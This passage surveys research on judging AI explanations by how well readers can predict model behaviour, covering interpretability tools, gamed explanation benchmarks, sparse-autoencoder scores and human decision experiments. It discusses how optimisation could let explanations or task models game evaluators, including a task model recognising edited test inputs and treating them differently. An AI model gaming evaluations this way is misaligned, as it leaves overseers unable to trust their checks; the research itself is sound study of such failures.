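Most of the gain came from the judges answering more questions. When they did answer, they were only 2 to 4 points more accurate. If a coin toss had settled every question they declined, the gains would have been about 16 and 7 points instead of 33 and 15. The explanations would still have helped, since the judges answered many more questions without becoming less accurate. But the gains of 33 and 15 points overstate the judges' advantage over volunteers who had no option to decline.

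The type of question affected the volunteers' accuracy much more than the explanation did. Without explanations, they were right 82% of the time when the edit changed a word like "all" or "some", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption. Explanations changed accuracy on each type by at most 6 percentage points. One starting question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, and explained that Oscars have a different shape, weight and purpose. The follow-up asked whether they could if somebody had altered them to meet the specifications for pins. A volunteer who focused on shape and weight would predict yes, while one who focused on purpose might predict no, and the explanation does not show which had more influence on GPT-4's answer.

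Sometimes an explanation misled a volunteer who had been right without it. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison was persuasive but did not determine GPT-4's answer. Volunteers did better when the explanation gave a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up.

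The explanations affected the judges' predictions. A judge can take a shortcut by predicting that the model will repeat its first answer. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, its explanations made the judges 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to do this on follow-ups written by language models. Fluent wording alone seems to have little effect. In their separate reading-comprehension experiment, Hong and Roth found that a judge benefited substantially from seeing the sentence that had most influenced the model's answer, but gained very little from a language model's fluent rewriting of the same evidence.

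None of this makes a language model a reliable substitute for a person. After reading the explanations, the weaker judge and the volunteers agreed on 82% of the follow-up questions that added a fact, but on only 30% of those that reversed an assumption. A developer who compared them on only one type of question could therefore misjudge how well they agree on another. The comparison covers only 28 people and 50 starting questions, so it cannot establish how other readers would differ.

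### Predicting unusual behaviour without an explanation

Many of these shortcuts work only when the simulator already knows how to do the task. Karvonen and colleagues made them harder to use by testing behaviour that a competent reader would not expect, such as Gemma's mistake about the random-number function. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs the task model 30 times on each prompt. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for surprising behaviour, edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

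The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were also hypotheses that the investigating model had chosen to test, so a predictor could not reject them as obviously absurd.

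They then tested whether three interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, helped other language models judge the claims. An activation oracle answers questions about this activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into labelled features. The table shows the results for claims about Gemma 3 27B. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a predictor ranks a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

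| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. Changing how much the predictors could query each tool didn't help, nor did an overnight search for better prompts.

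The tools did influence the predictors. With Opus 4.8, each tool changed about 8 to 16% of the answers, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, which led the predictor to answer that changing the default would make no difference. Without those descriptions, the predictor had correctly identified the default as the source of the name.

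The tools' outputs usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims. Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with earlier tests in which the same kinds of tools helped uncover habits that researchers had trained into a model. Such a habit can show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, while the cause of a natural mistake is often an ordinary part of the prompt.

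### Training on the results of experiments

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data, in two ways. In the first, they gave a model one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. Both models, Qwen3 8B and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B, improved substantially on new claims, including claims from simulated safety tests, which were not a source of training data. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's, which was given the same conversations.

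The skill also carried over to planted hints, although the training did not target them. In one test, users described a quarrel and gave their own opinion of who was in the wrong. Before training, Qwen3 8B always answered that it would have reached a different verdict without the user's opinion. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. On exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still said far too often that a hint had changed its answer when it had not. Hase and Potts's training, by contrast, used planted cues.

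Good predictions of this kind need not come from self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about one of them, the model being described did no better than the other. A yes/no answer also explains little, because someone must already have thought of the edit to ask about it. An auditor who never suspects the parameter names will not ask whether renaming them would matter.

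The second kind of training addressed this by teaching the models to write open-ended reports listing the causes of a behaviour and the supporting experiments. Five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, judged claims with and without these reports. Before training, the models' explanations did not help. After training, they helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

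Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. This is plausible because the models learned to imitate reports full of exact results, such as how often an error occurred after each change of name. Even a rough guide to what matters in a long conversation may help a weak simulator, but a strong one can already judge most claims from the conversation, so a precise but wrong report can replace its own better judgement.

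In the hint tests on quarrels, the trained Qwen3 8B's explanations also attributed the verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected it and 82% of those where it had not. An auditor who checked only the first group would wrongly conclude that the explanations were reliable. The larger model's explanations distinguished the two groups better, at 61% and 31%.

These tests may understate what the models learned. An explanation can be right about the main cause but irrelevant to the edit being tested, and the strongest simulators leave little room for improvement. For behaviours with a single clear trigger, the trained models named the trigger more often. Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the same process generated both the training data and the test.

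### The case for testing on a proxy

Karvonen and colleagues defend their test as a proxy for questions that nobody can check. This defence applies especially to interpretability tools. Developers already use these tools on such questions, for instance to look for whether a model has recognised a test without saying so, and they cannot tell how far to trust the results. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, that is a bad sign for its results on the questions nobody can check.

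They also answer the objection that such tools are meant for suggesting hypotheses, not for choosing between them. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. If plausible causes are this easy to think of, choosing the right one is the harder job, and their test measures how well that is done. However, the researchers tried only four cases and knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions.

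Karvonen and colleagues' test covers only causes that someone can remove by editing the prompt. When a model recognises that it is being tested without saying so, it could be using a concept that the prompt never mentions. This behaviour may therefore be more like the trained-in habits that the tools did help to find. The negative result is strong evidence about mistakes triggered by the prompt, but weaker evidence about hidden motives.

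### Flaws that optimisation could exploit

Most of these flaws appeared in explanations that nobody had optimised for simulation accuracy. The classifiers' explanations and GPT-4's answers to the volunteers did not come from such training, and neither did Karvonen and colleagues' reports, which the models learned by imitation. The misleading reports are therefore not an example of Goodhart's law, even though they came from training.

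If a simulator can solve the task on its own, changing the explanation hardly changes the score, so an explanation writer has little to exploit. The danger is greater if the developer also trains the task model, because the model could then raise simulation accuracy by giving the answers the simulator already expects, without improving its explanations.

Leakage is easier to exploit. People's explanations leak most of the time, but they usually contain something else too. Optimisation could favour explanations that contain only the leak, and in the invented pool described earlier, a 1% share of bad leaks was enough to spoil a large search. The baseline that named the classes shows that such an explanation can win a real test. The researchers built it by hand, but a developer looking for the highest score when class names were hidden would have chosen it. Training can also change how often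 explanations leak. When Hase and colleagues penalised leakage, the share of leaking explanations fell from 86% to 75% in one experiment. They did not report what happens without the penalty.

Adding human approval to the reward might not help. Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how well explanations supported a model's answers, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. The leakage-adjusted score had no clear relationship with the ratings.

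Scoring rules can create a similar incentive. If refusing to guess counts as an error, an explanation can raise the score by making the simulator more likely to answer, even if the answers are no more accurate. Training on such a score could favour a confident tone, although none of these experiments tested this.

The choice of simulator matters even without further training. A developer who used only a weak simulator to choose between Karvonen and colleagues' trained and untrained explanations would have picked the trained ones, which made the strongest simulators less accurate.

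## Explanation benchmarks that lost validity

Some measures of explanation quality other than simulation accuracy have been optimisation targets for years. People have deliberately exploited some of these measures, one leaderboard seems to have become less informative over time, and some scores were weak guides to quality from the start.

### Removing the highlighted words

Many explanations of text classifiers highlight the words that supposedly mattered most. Two common scores test these highlights by running the classifier on altered text. Comprehensiveness is how far the classifier's confidence in its answer falls without the highlighted words, and sufficiency is how its confidence changes with only those words. Both scores are part of ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2019.

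Let $f(x)$ be the model's confidence in its answer on the full text $x$, $e$ the highlighted words, and $x \setminus e$ the remaining words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x).$$

This version of sufficiency, from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024), reverses the original sign so that higher is better. The paper gives the example of a short film review, "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model is 70% confident that the review is positive, and the explanation highlights "like" and "acting is great". The model's confidence is 80% on the highlighted words alone, so sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Its confidence is 40% on the remaining words, "I this movie. The", so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The two scores add up to the confidence on the highlighted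 words minus the confidence on the remaining words, $f(e) - f(x \setminus e)$, which cannot exceed 1.

Neither the highlighted words nor the leftovers look like a real review, and Hsia and colleagues exploited this. They trained a second model to tell original texts, highlighted words and leftovers apart. Originals went to the task model as usual. The combined system reported 100% confidence in the original answer for highlighted words and 0% for leftovers. In the example, sufficiency rises to 0.3 and comprehensiveness to 0.7, although the system's answer to the review and the words it highlights are unchanged.

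The table shows the combined score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Attention, integrated gradients and LIME are established ways of choosing words to highlight.

| Highlighting method | Original system | System with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Random words | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With the exploit, random highlights scored far higher than any real method scored without it. On a set of film reviews, the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The second model recognised 99% of the original texts, so the system's ordinary predictions and explanations hardly changed.

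This shows that an explanation can score highly without being good, but not that researchers had been inflating their scores this way. The exploit also requires control of the task model. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, optimised the same two scores without changing the model and got much more encouraging results.

Zhou and Shah asked why anyone should use LIME if comprehensiveness and sufficiency really measure quality, since a program can search for the highlights that score best. Theirs tried each word as the most important, kept the 100 best partial rankings, added a second word to each, and continued until it had ranked the whole sentence. On short film reviews, this produced a combined score of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for LIME and 0.58 for SHAP. (They averaged over every possible number of highlighted words, so these figures are not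 comparable with those in the table.)

Zhou and Shah had expected that searching for the word highlights with the best benchmark scores might overfit to those scores or exploit quirks of the model. They found no strong evidence that the search was exploiting the model. Its explanations also did well on average on several related scores, and were competitive in tests where the researchers knew which words should matter. The case study used one classifier and sentences averaging 19 words, and longer texts might be easier to exploit. Still, optimising these scores seems to have been fairly harmless when the search could change only the highlights.

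### A test designed to catch leakage

Some systems first select a few words or pixels and then classify the input from that selection alone. If a developer trains both steps together, the first step can learn to encode the label in its selection, a form of label leakage. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that one such system could identify handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel, because the first step had already classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

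EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator to detect when a system's choice of input parts encodes the answer. Researchers train the evaluator to predict the correct label from inputs with randomly hidden parts, then test how accurately it predicts from the selected parts alone. Because the evaluator never trains alongside the selector, it cannot learn any such encoding. If the system is accurate but the evaluator does badly on the same selections, the selections probably encode the answer.

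Hsia and colleagues found two ways to pass this test with explanations that only encoded the answer. They counted such an explanation as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% below the system's.

The first method took the system's answer, say "positive", and highlighted the words in the review most typical of positive reviews in the training data. With ten words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, just enough to avoid detection. With longer explanations, its accuracy reached 92.5%, the same as the system's. The second method queried the evaluator and highlighted any single word that made it give the desired answer, which was enough to match the system exactly. To work without access to the evaluator, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it and chose words by majority vote. These explanations passed the accuracy test once they had about 50 words.

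The first method has some justification, because words typical of positive reviews are real evidence that a review is positive, and EVAL-X rewards evidence for the label. But the method uses nothing about the model except its answer. Two models that reached the same answer for different reasons would receive identical explanations, so a perfect EVAL-X score cannot establish faithfulness. The second method is a clearer case of Goodhart's law because it searches for whatever the evaluator will accept.

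### A leaderboard over three years

These exploits were deliberate. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied the HotpotQA leaderboard to find out whether ordinary competition can also make a measure less valid. In HotpotQA, a system reads a question and passages from ten Wikipedia articles, answers the question, and explains its answer by selecting the sentences that support it.

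The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which combines the accuracy of the answer with the overlap between the sentences the system selected and a reference set that annotators chose. One question asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. A system gave the right answer but selected only one of the two reference sentences, along with an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Half of its selection was correct and it found half of the reference set, so its joint F1 for this question would be 0.5.

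Overlap with a reference explanation was already a doubtful measure of quality. In *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021), Jansen and colleagues found that overlap scores could underestimate quality by up to 36% compared with full expert judgements, and that the error was larger for some models than for others. Schuff and colleagues asked whether the measure had also become worse with use.

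Schuff and colleagues recruited 75 crowdworkers to rate ten real systems from the leaderboard and five synthetic ones, such as a system that gave correct answers with randomly chosen sentences. Each participant saw 25 questions answered by a single system, so each system had five raters. Participants rated, among other things, whether the explanation helped them judge the answer and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached it. The researchers then calculated the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings for systems submitted within a 12-month window, which they moved forward through three years of submissions. The correlation fell from moderately positive to low and, for some ratings, negative.

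This is what Goodhart's law would predict, but the evidence is weak. One of the ten real systems had no joint F1 score, which leaves nine spread over three years, or about three in an average window. With so few systems, a small change in the ranking can change the correlation a lot. Schuff and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they agree on none. Swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings lowers τ from 1 to 0.67 with four systems and to 0.33 with three. Chance could also have affected the ratings a lot, because each system had only five raters and nobody rated more than one system.

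All the ratings came from the same study, so a change in users' expectations over the years cannot explain the decline, but changes in the systems could. Later submissions may have differed in design or explanation length. If their scores were closer together, that alone would tend to lower the correlation. A low correlation among strong systems is also compatible with steady improvement. The same real system had the highest joint F1 and the highest usability rating, which suggests that competition on the leaderboard had produced something users valued.

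The ratings of the synthetic systems cast more doubt on the measure. One system gave the correct answers with exactly the reference sentences, for a perfect joint F1 of 1.00, yet seven of the nine real systems had higher usability ratings. Another gave the correct answers with every sentence from all ten articles. Its joint F1 was 0.12, but its usability rating was slightly higher than the perfect system's (0.86 against 0.83). With five raters per system, that small difference may be due to chance, but the large difference in joint F1 clearly produced no matching difference in ratings. Systems with higher scores were therefore not necessarily closer to what users wanted.

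### Scores for sparse autoencoders

Ideally, each feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model's internal activity would correspond to one concept, but nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check the features against. Developers therefore train the autoencoder to reconstruct the activity accurately while using few features at a time, and they have mostly judged new designs by how well they balance these two goals.

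Training an autoencoder to activate few features at a time can make those features less interpretable. One way this happens is called feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal". A text about pigs should activate both, but training can reduce the number of active features by making the "mammal" feature not activate on pigs. Anyone who relies on the "mammal" feature to find mammals will then miss the pigs.

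*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 autoencoders on eight measures and found that gains on the usual proxies did not reliably improve results on the other measures. Enlarging most designs from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction but worsened absorption. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was much better at keeping concepts separate. A developer who looked only at the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction would have rejected it because its reconstruction was slightly worse.

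Some of the new measures also turned out to be unreliable. Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, audited six of them a year later in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). The audit used artificial data with 16,384 known features, which made it possible to build a perfect autoencoder. One SAEBench measure, spurious correlation removal, tests whether switching off a few features can remove a bias from a classifier, such as the assumption that doctors are men. On this measure, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, scores on this measure and a related one, targeted probe perturbation, got worse during training at some settings, which would suggest that an untrained autoencoder was better.

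Chanin recommends abandoning both measures. Both had supported the case for Matryoshka, though that design also led on measures that Chanin did not reject. The most reliable measure tested whether small groups of features could identify known concepts across 113 datasets, but even it was poor at distinguishing similar designs. On several other measures, repeating the training with three random seeds produced three different winners. Researchers who adopt the winner each time could spend years following noise, even if nobody exploits a flaw in the measures.

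SAEBench also includes a test closely similar to forward simulation. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The automated interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this score on autoencoders that they had prevented from learning normally. In the most successful version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point, which is a fairly loose constraint. These autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and nearly matched them on two other standard measures. When they instead fixed at random which patterns of activity each feature responded to, only about 30% of features scored above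 0.7. The score can detect severe damage, but a high value is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar problem with image data, where only the paper's own measures clearly separated trained autoencoders from both untrained ones and random activity.

### From scores to practical tasks

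Developers can use these features to steer a model, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. Amplifying a "cake" feature, for example, should make the model write about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared each autoencoder's automated interpretability score with how well its features steered the model.

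Kendall's τ between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs. The link seemed stronger for autoencoders that used few features at a time and disappeared for those that used many. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most affected the model's next word, steering improved substantially, but its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

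Nobody had trained these autoencoders to raise their interpretability scores, so this is evidence that the score was already a weak proxy, not that optimisation had made it one. It also suggests that if developers began to optimise the score, moderate improvements might bring somewhat better steering, but the score would be little help in finding the best features for steering.

Features can do poorly on a practical task and still be useful. Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded from AxBench, a steering benchmark, that simple methods outperform sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this. They matched features to topics using online posts that people had already tagged, and kept only features that seemed likely to affect the model's output. Steering then worked almost as well as LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes little compute, but less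 well than asking the model to mention the topic. They also tuned the strength of each feature separately, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all, so better labels may not account for the whole improvement. The earlier poor result was at least partly due to how features were chosen and labelled, which is easy to miss in a score for the whole autoencoder.

### What carries over to forward simulation

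Forward simulation is less exposed to the exploit that inflated comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. That exploit changed the model's behaviour only on fragments that no user would submit. If loan officers predict recommendations on real applications, the task model can become more predictable only by changing recommendations that matter to the bank. Counterfactual simulation offers less protection when the changed inputs look artificial, because a task model trained on the score could learn to recognise edited applications and treat them more simply than real ones, although this risk remains hypothetical.

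The problem with HotpotQA's reference sentences does not directly apply to forward simulation either, because there is no reference explanation to imitate. An explanation in an unexpected form can still score well if it helps the reader predict the model's output.

The EVAL-X result is much more relevant because an automated simulator is also a program that developers can query or imitate. Four imitations of EVAL-X were enough to find words that the real evaluator would accept, so checking trained explanations with a fresh copy of the same simulator would offer little reassurance. A different kind of simulator, or a person, would be a stronger check.

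A description of an autoencoder feature can predict when the feature will be active even if the feature has little to do with how the model works. Likewise, an explanation can predict a model's answers from something that is only correlated with their cause. In the earlier example, an explanation based on low income predicted 90% of the decisions of a bank that actually refused people by postcode.

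A researcher could easily adapt Chanin's check with a perfect autoencoder to this case by building a task model that follows a known rule and seeing whether the true explanation gets the highest score. In the bank example it would, because "postcode" predicts all hundred decisions. But if the test included only applicants whose postcode and income predicted the same decision, both explanations would score 100%, and the measure would fail the check even before anyone had optimised for it.

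## Simulation accuracy and decision quality

A loan officer who can predict every recommendation a system makes still has to decide whether to follow it. The recommendation is usually already on the screen, so the officer does not need to predict it, but does need to know whether the applicant will repay. Martens and colleagues make the same point from the applicant's side, distinguishing why a system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy.

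A person can correctly predict a model's output but make the wrong decision, or the reverse. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), participants chose a bird's species after seeing an explanation of a model's classification. Their choice counted as successful simulation if it matched the model's, and as correct if it matched the real species, so no choice could be both when the model was wrong.

Researchers nevertheless use simulation accuracy as a proxy for usefulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses an automated reader's simulation accuracy to estimate how useful explanations are to people, because earlier work found that such scores correlate with people's own evaluations of usefulness. But people can find an explanation useful without making better decisions.

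### Two explanations of the same model

Suppose a model is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, and a developer must choose between two explanations of it. With explanation A, users can predict 95% of the model's answers, but they accept all its advice, right or wrong. With explanation B, they can predict only 80% of the answers, but they accept 95% of the right advice and reject 60% of the wrong advice.

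Let $p$ be the share of advice that is right, $a$ the share of right advice that users accept, and $r$ the share of wrong advice that they reject. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so

$$\text{share of correct decisions} = pa + (1-p)r.$$

For A this is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. For B it is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.8625.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
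|---|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Right advice accepted | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 86.25% |

A developer who selects on simulation accuracy will pick A, and users will make about 11 more mistakes per hundred decisions. Simulation accuracy does not appear in the formula, so it can affect decisions only by changing which advice people accept.

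Explanation A might state the model's main rule clearly without indicating when the rule fails. Explanation B might describe the rule less exactly but mention that the model's training data included very few seasonal workers. That warning would do little to help an officer predict the model's output, but it would give the officer a reason to check the model's advice about a fruit picker.

B leads to better decisions than accepting everything only if users reject more wrong advice than right advice, which requires $(1-p)r > p(1-a)$. At B's rates, this holds when the model is right less than about 92% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, B would give 93.25% correct decisions and A would give 95%. Users of A would still not be relying on the model appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system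 are merely complying with it. Decision quality and appropriate reliance can therefore also favour different explanations.

### Errors concentrated in a small group

Average simulation accuracy can also hide consistent errors for a minority of applicants. Suppose one explanation gives officers a rule that predicts the model perfectly for 95% of applicants and never for the other 5%. Another gives them a rule that is 93% accurate for everyone. The first explanation has the higher simulation accuracy.

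Among 1,000 applicants, the uneven rule produces 50 wrong predictions and the even rule 70. But all 50 of the uneven rule's errors are in the same small group, for which the even rule would make only three or four. For example, the uneven rule might be that high incomes lead to approval, when the model in fact refuses 50 applicants who have high incomes but are self-employed. Officers using the rule would tell all 50 to expect a loan. They would also miss that the model treats self-employed people differently, which may be the most important thing for the bank to find out.

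The uneven rule would score higher for any group smaller than 7% of applicants, however much the errors harm its members. A small test might miss the problem. If the bank tests the rules on 20 random applicants, there is a 36% chance that none of them belongs to the group, in which case the uneven rule will score 100%.

Choosing the uneven rule is reasonable if every wrong prediction does the same harm, since 50 errors are better than 70. The choice becomes biased when concentrated errors do more harm, either because the same people suffer all of them or because they coincide with the model's own mistakes. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal the difference, 0% against 93%, but only if somebody thought to examine self-employed applicants.

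### Predicting and deciding about the same meals

Both cases are invented, so they show only that simulation accuracy and decision quality can diverge. Buçinca and colleagues compared the two tasks directly, using the pictures of meals mentioned earlier. In both experiments, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each of 24 plates, and it was right on 75% of them. The explanations showed similar meals for half of the plates and listed ingredients for the other half.

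In the first experiment, 183 participants predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 other participants made their own decisions. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendations alone, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
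| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust when predicting (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when deciding (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by predictors | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by decision-makers | 37% | 63% |

Neither type of explanation was clearly better on simulation accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people made the correct decision 15 percentage points more often when shown similar meals than when shown ingredient lists. When the AI was right, they did slightly better with ingredient lists, but the difference was not statistically significant.

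The advantage of similar meals almost disappears when all decisions are averaged, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The figures in the table imply that about 74% of decisions were correct with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct 75% of the time. The choice of explanation therefore matters most where missing an AI error is much worse than rejecting good advice.

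Explanations helped overall. People made 46% of decisions correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. They also trusted the AI more with explanations (3.56 against 3.17).

The reversal in preferences is a problem for anyone who would rather ask users directly which explanations help. Decision-makers preferred ingredient lists, which 68% found more helpful, but they caught fewer errors with them than with similar meals. The predictors did prefer similar meals, but they were doing a different task.

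The comparison has limits. Only 65 people saw explanations while deciding, and each saw about three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and found the same main effects, which makes a chance result less likely. But the tasks differed in more than their goal, because predictors saw the true fat content of each plate and the explanations for decision-makers also indicated the AI's recommendation. Nobody had optimised the explanations, so the study does not show how either measure would behave under optimisation pressure.

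### The cost of paying attention

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People tend to avoid hard thinking when they can. Someone who has to predict an AI's decision must attend to its explanations and will prefer ones that are easier to use, while someone who only has to make their own decision can skip a demanding explanation and accept the AI's recommendation. On this account, decision-makers found the ingredient lists too much work and relied on the AI. They may also have thought the AI more competent because its explanations looked demanding.

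Part of this fits the data. The predictors rated ingredient lists as slightly more mentally demanding than similar meals (2.94 versus 2.79 on a five-point scale), and 61% said the lists required more thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while doing the decision task, which presumably made them pay closer attention. Eight preferred similar meals, as the predictors had.

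The account is plausible but largely untested. The decision-makers did not rate mental effort, and 11 people are too few to settle the matter. The prediction task also may not have forced people to study the explanations as much as the account assumes. Since they could see the true fat content, they could have ignored the explanations, given the true answer every time, and matched the AI on 75% of plates. They actually matched it on 64%.

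A simulation test measures what readers can learn from an explanation when they have to use it. If the account is right, training on such a test could produce explanations that help readers who study them carefully but that a busy loan officer might not read at all.

Explanations that show similar cases are not always better at preventing overreliance. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues in which people over-relied on a confident but wrong AI more when they saw examples than when they saw rules or important features. Neither experiment therefore supports a general ranking of explanation types.

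### Easier to predict but no easier to correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran a stronger test, because the same people both predicted the model's output and made decisions with it. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used two features of each apartment for some participants and eight for others, and only some participants could see its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for almost all of them, the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

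In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

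The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same results.

The formula seems to have given people too much information and drawn their attention away from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost vanished when people saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Most of this evidence comes from a single, artificial apartment, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unclear. But anyone who had chosen the presentation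 by simulation accuracy would have picked the two-feature formula, which didn't help people with ordinary apartments and made them do worse on the unusual one.

People can also predict a model well without understanding it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify charts, using highlights showing which part of each chart had mattered. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. This finding was exploratory, but it shows how someone who predicts a model well might still supervise it poorly. An officer who misunderstands the model may predict its usual recommendations and still question the wrong ones.

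### Accepting more advice without deciding better

Recent experiments with language models show how an explanation can change people's behaviour without improving it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation in either neutral or more persuasive language.

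People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, but their decisions were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that the additional good and bad decisions roughly cancelled out, because acceptance of wrong predictions had risen at least as much as acceptance of right ones in some conditions. In the formula above, $a$ had risen and $r$ had fallen. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, also found no gain in accuracy from well-written explanations on five tasks, but they used language models instead of human readers.

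*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions where the AI had low confidence, 77% of people adopted its suggestion when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the correct answer only 29% of the time. When a question has more than two possible answers, rejecting a wrong suggestion does not guarantee a correct answer, so the formula for yes-or-no questions would overestimate people's accuracy.

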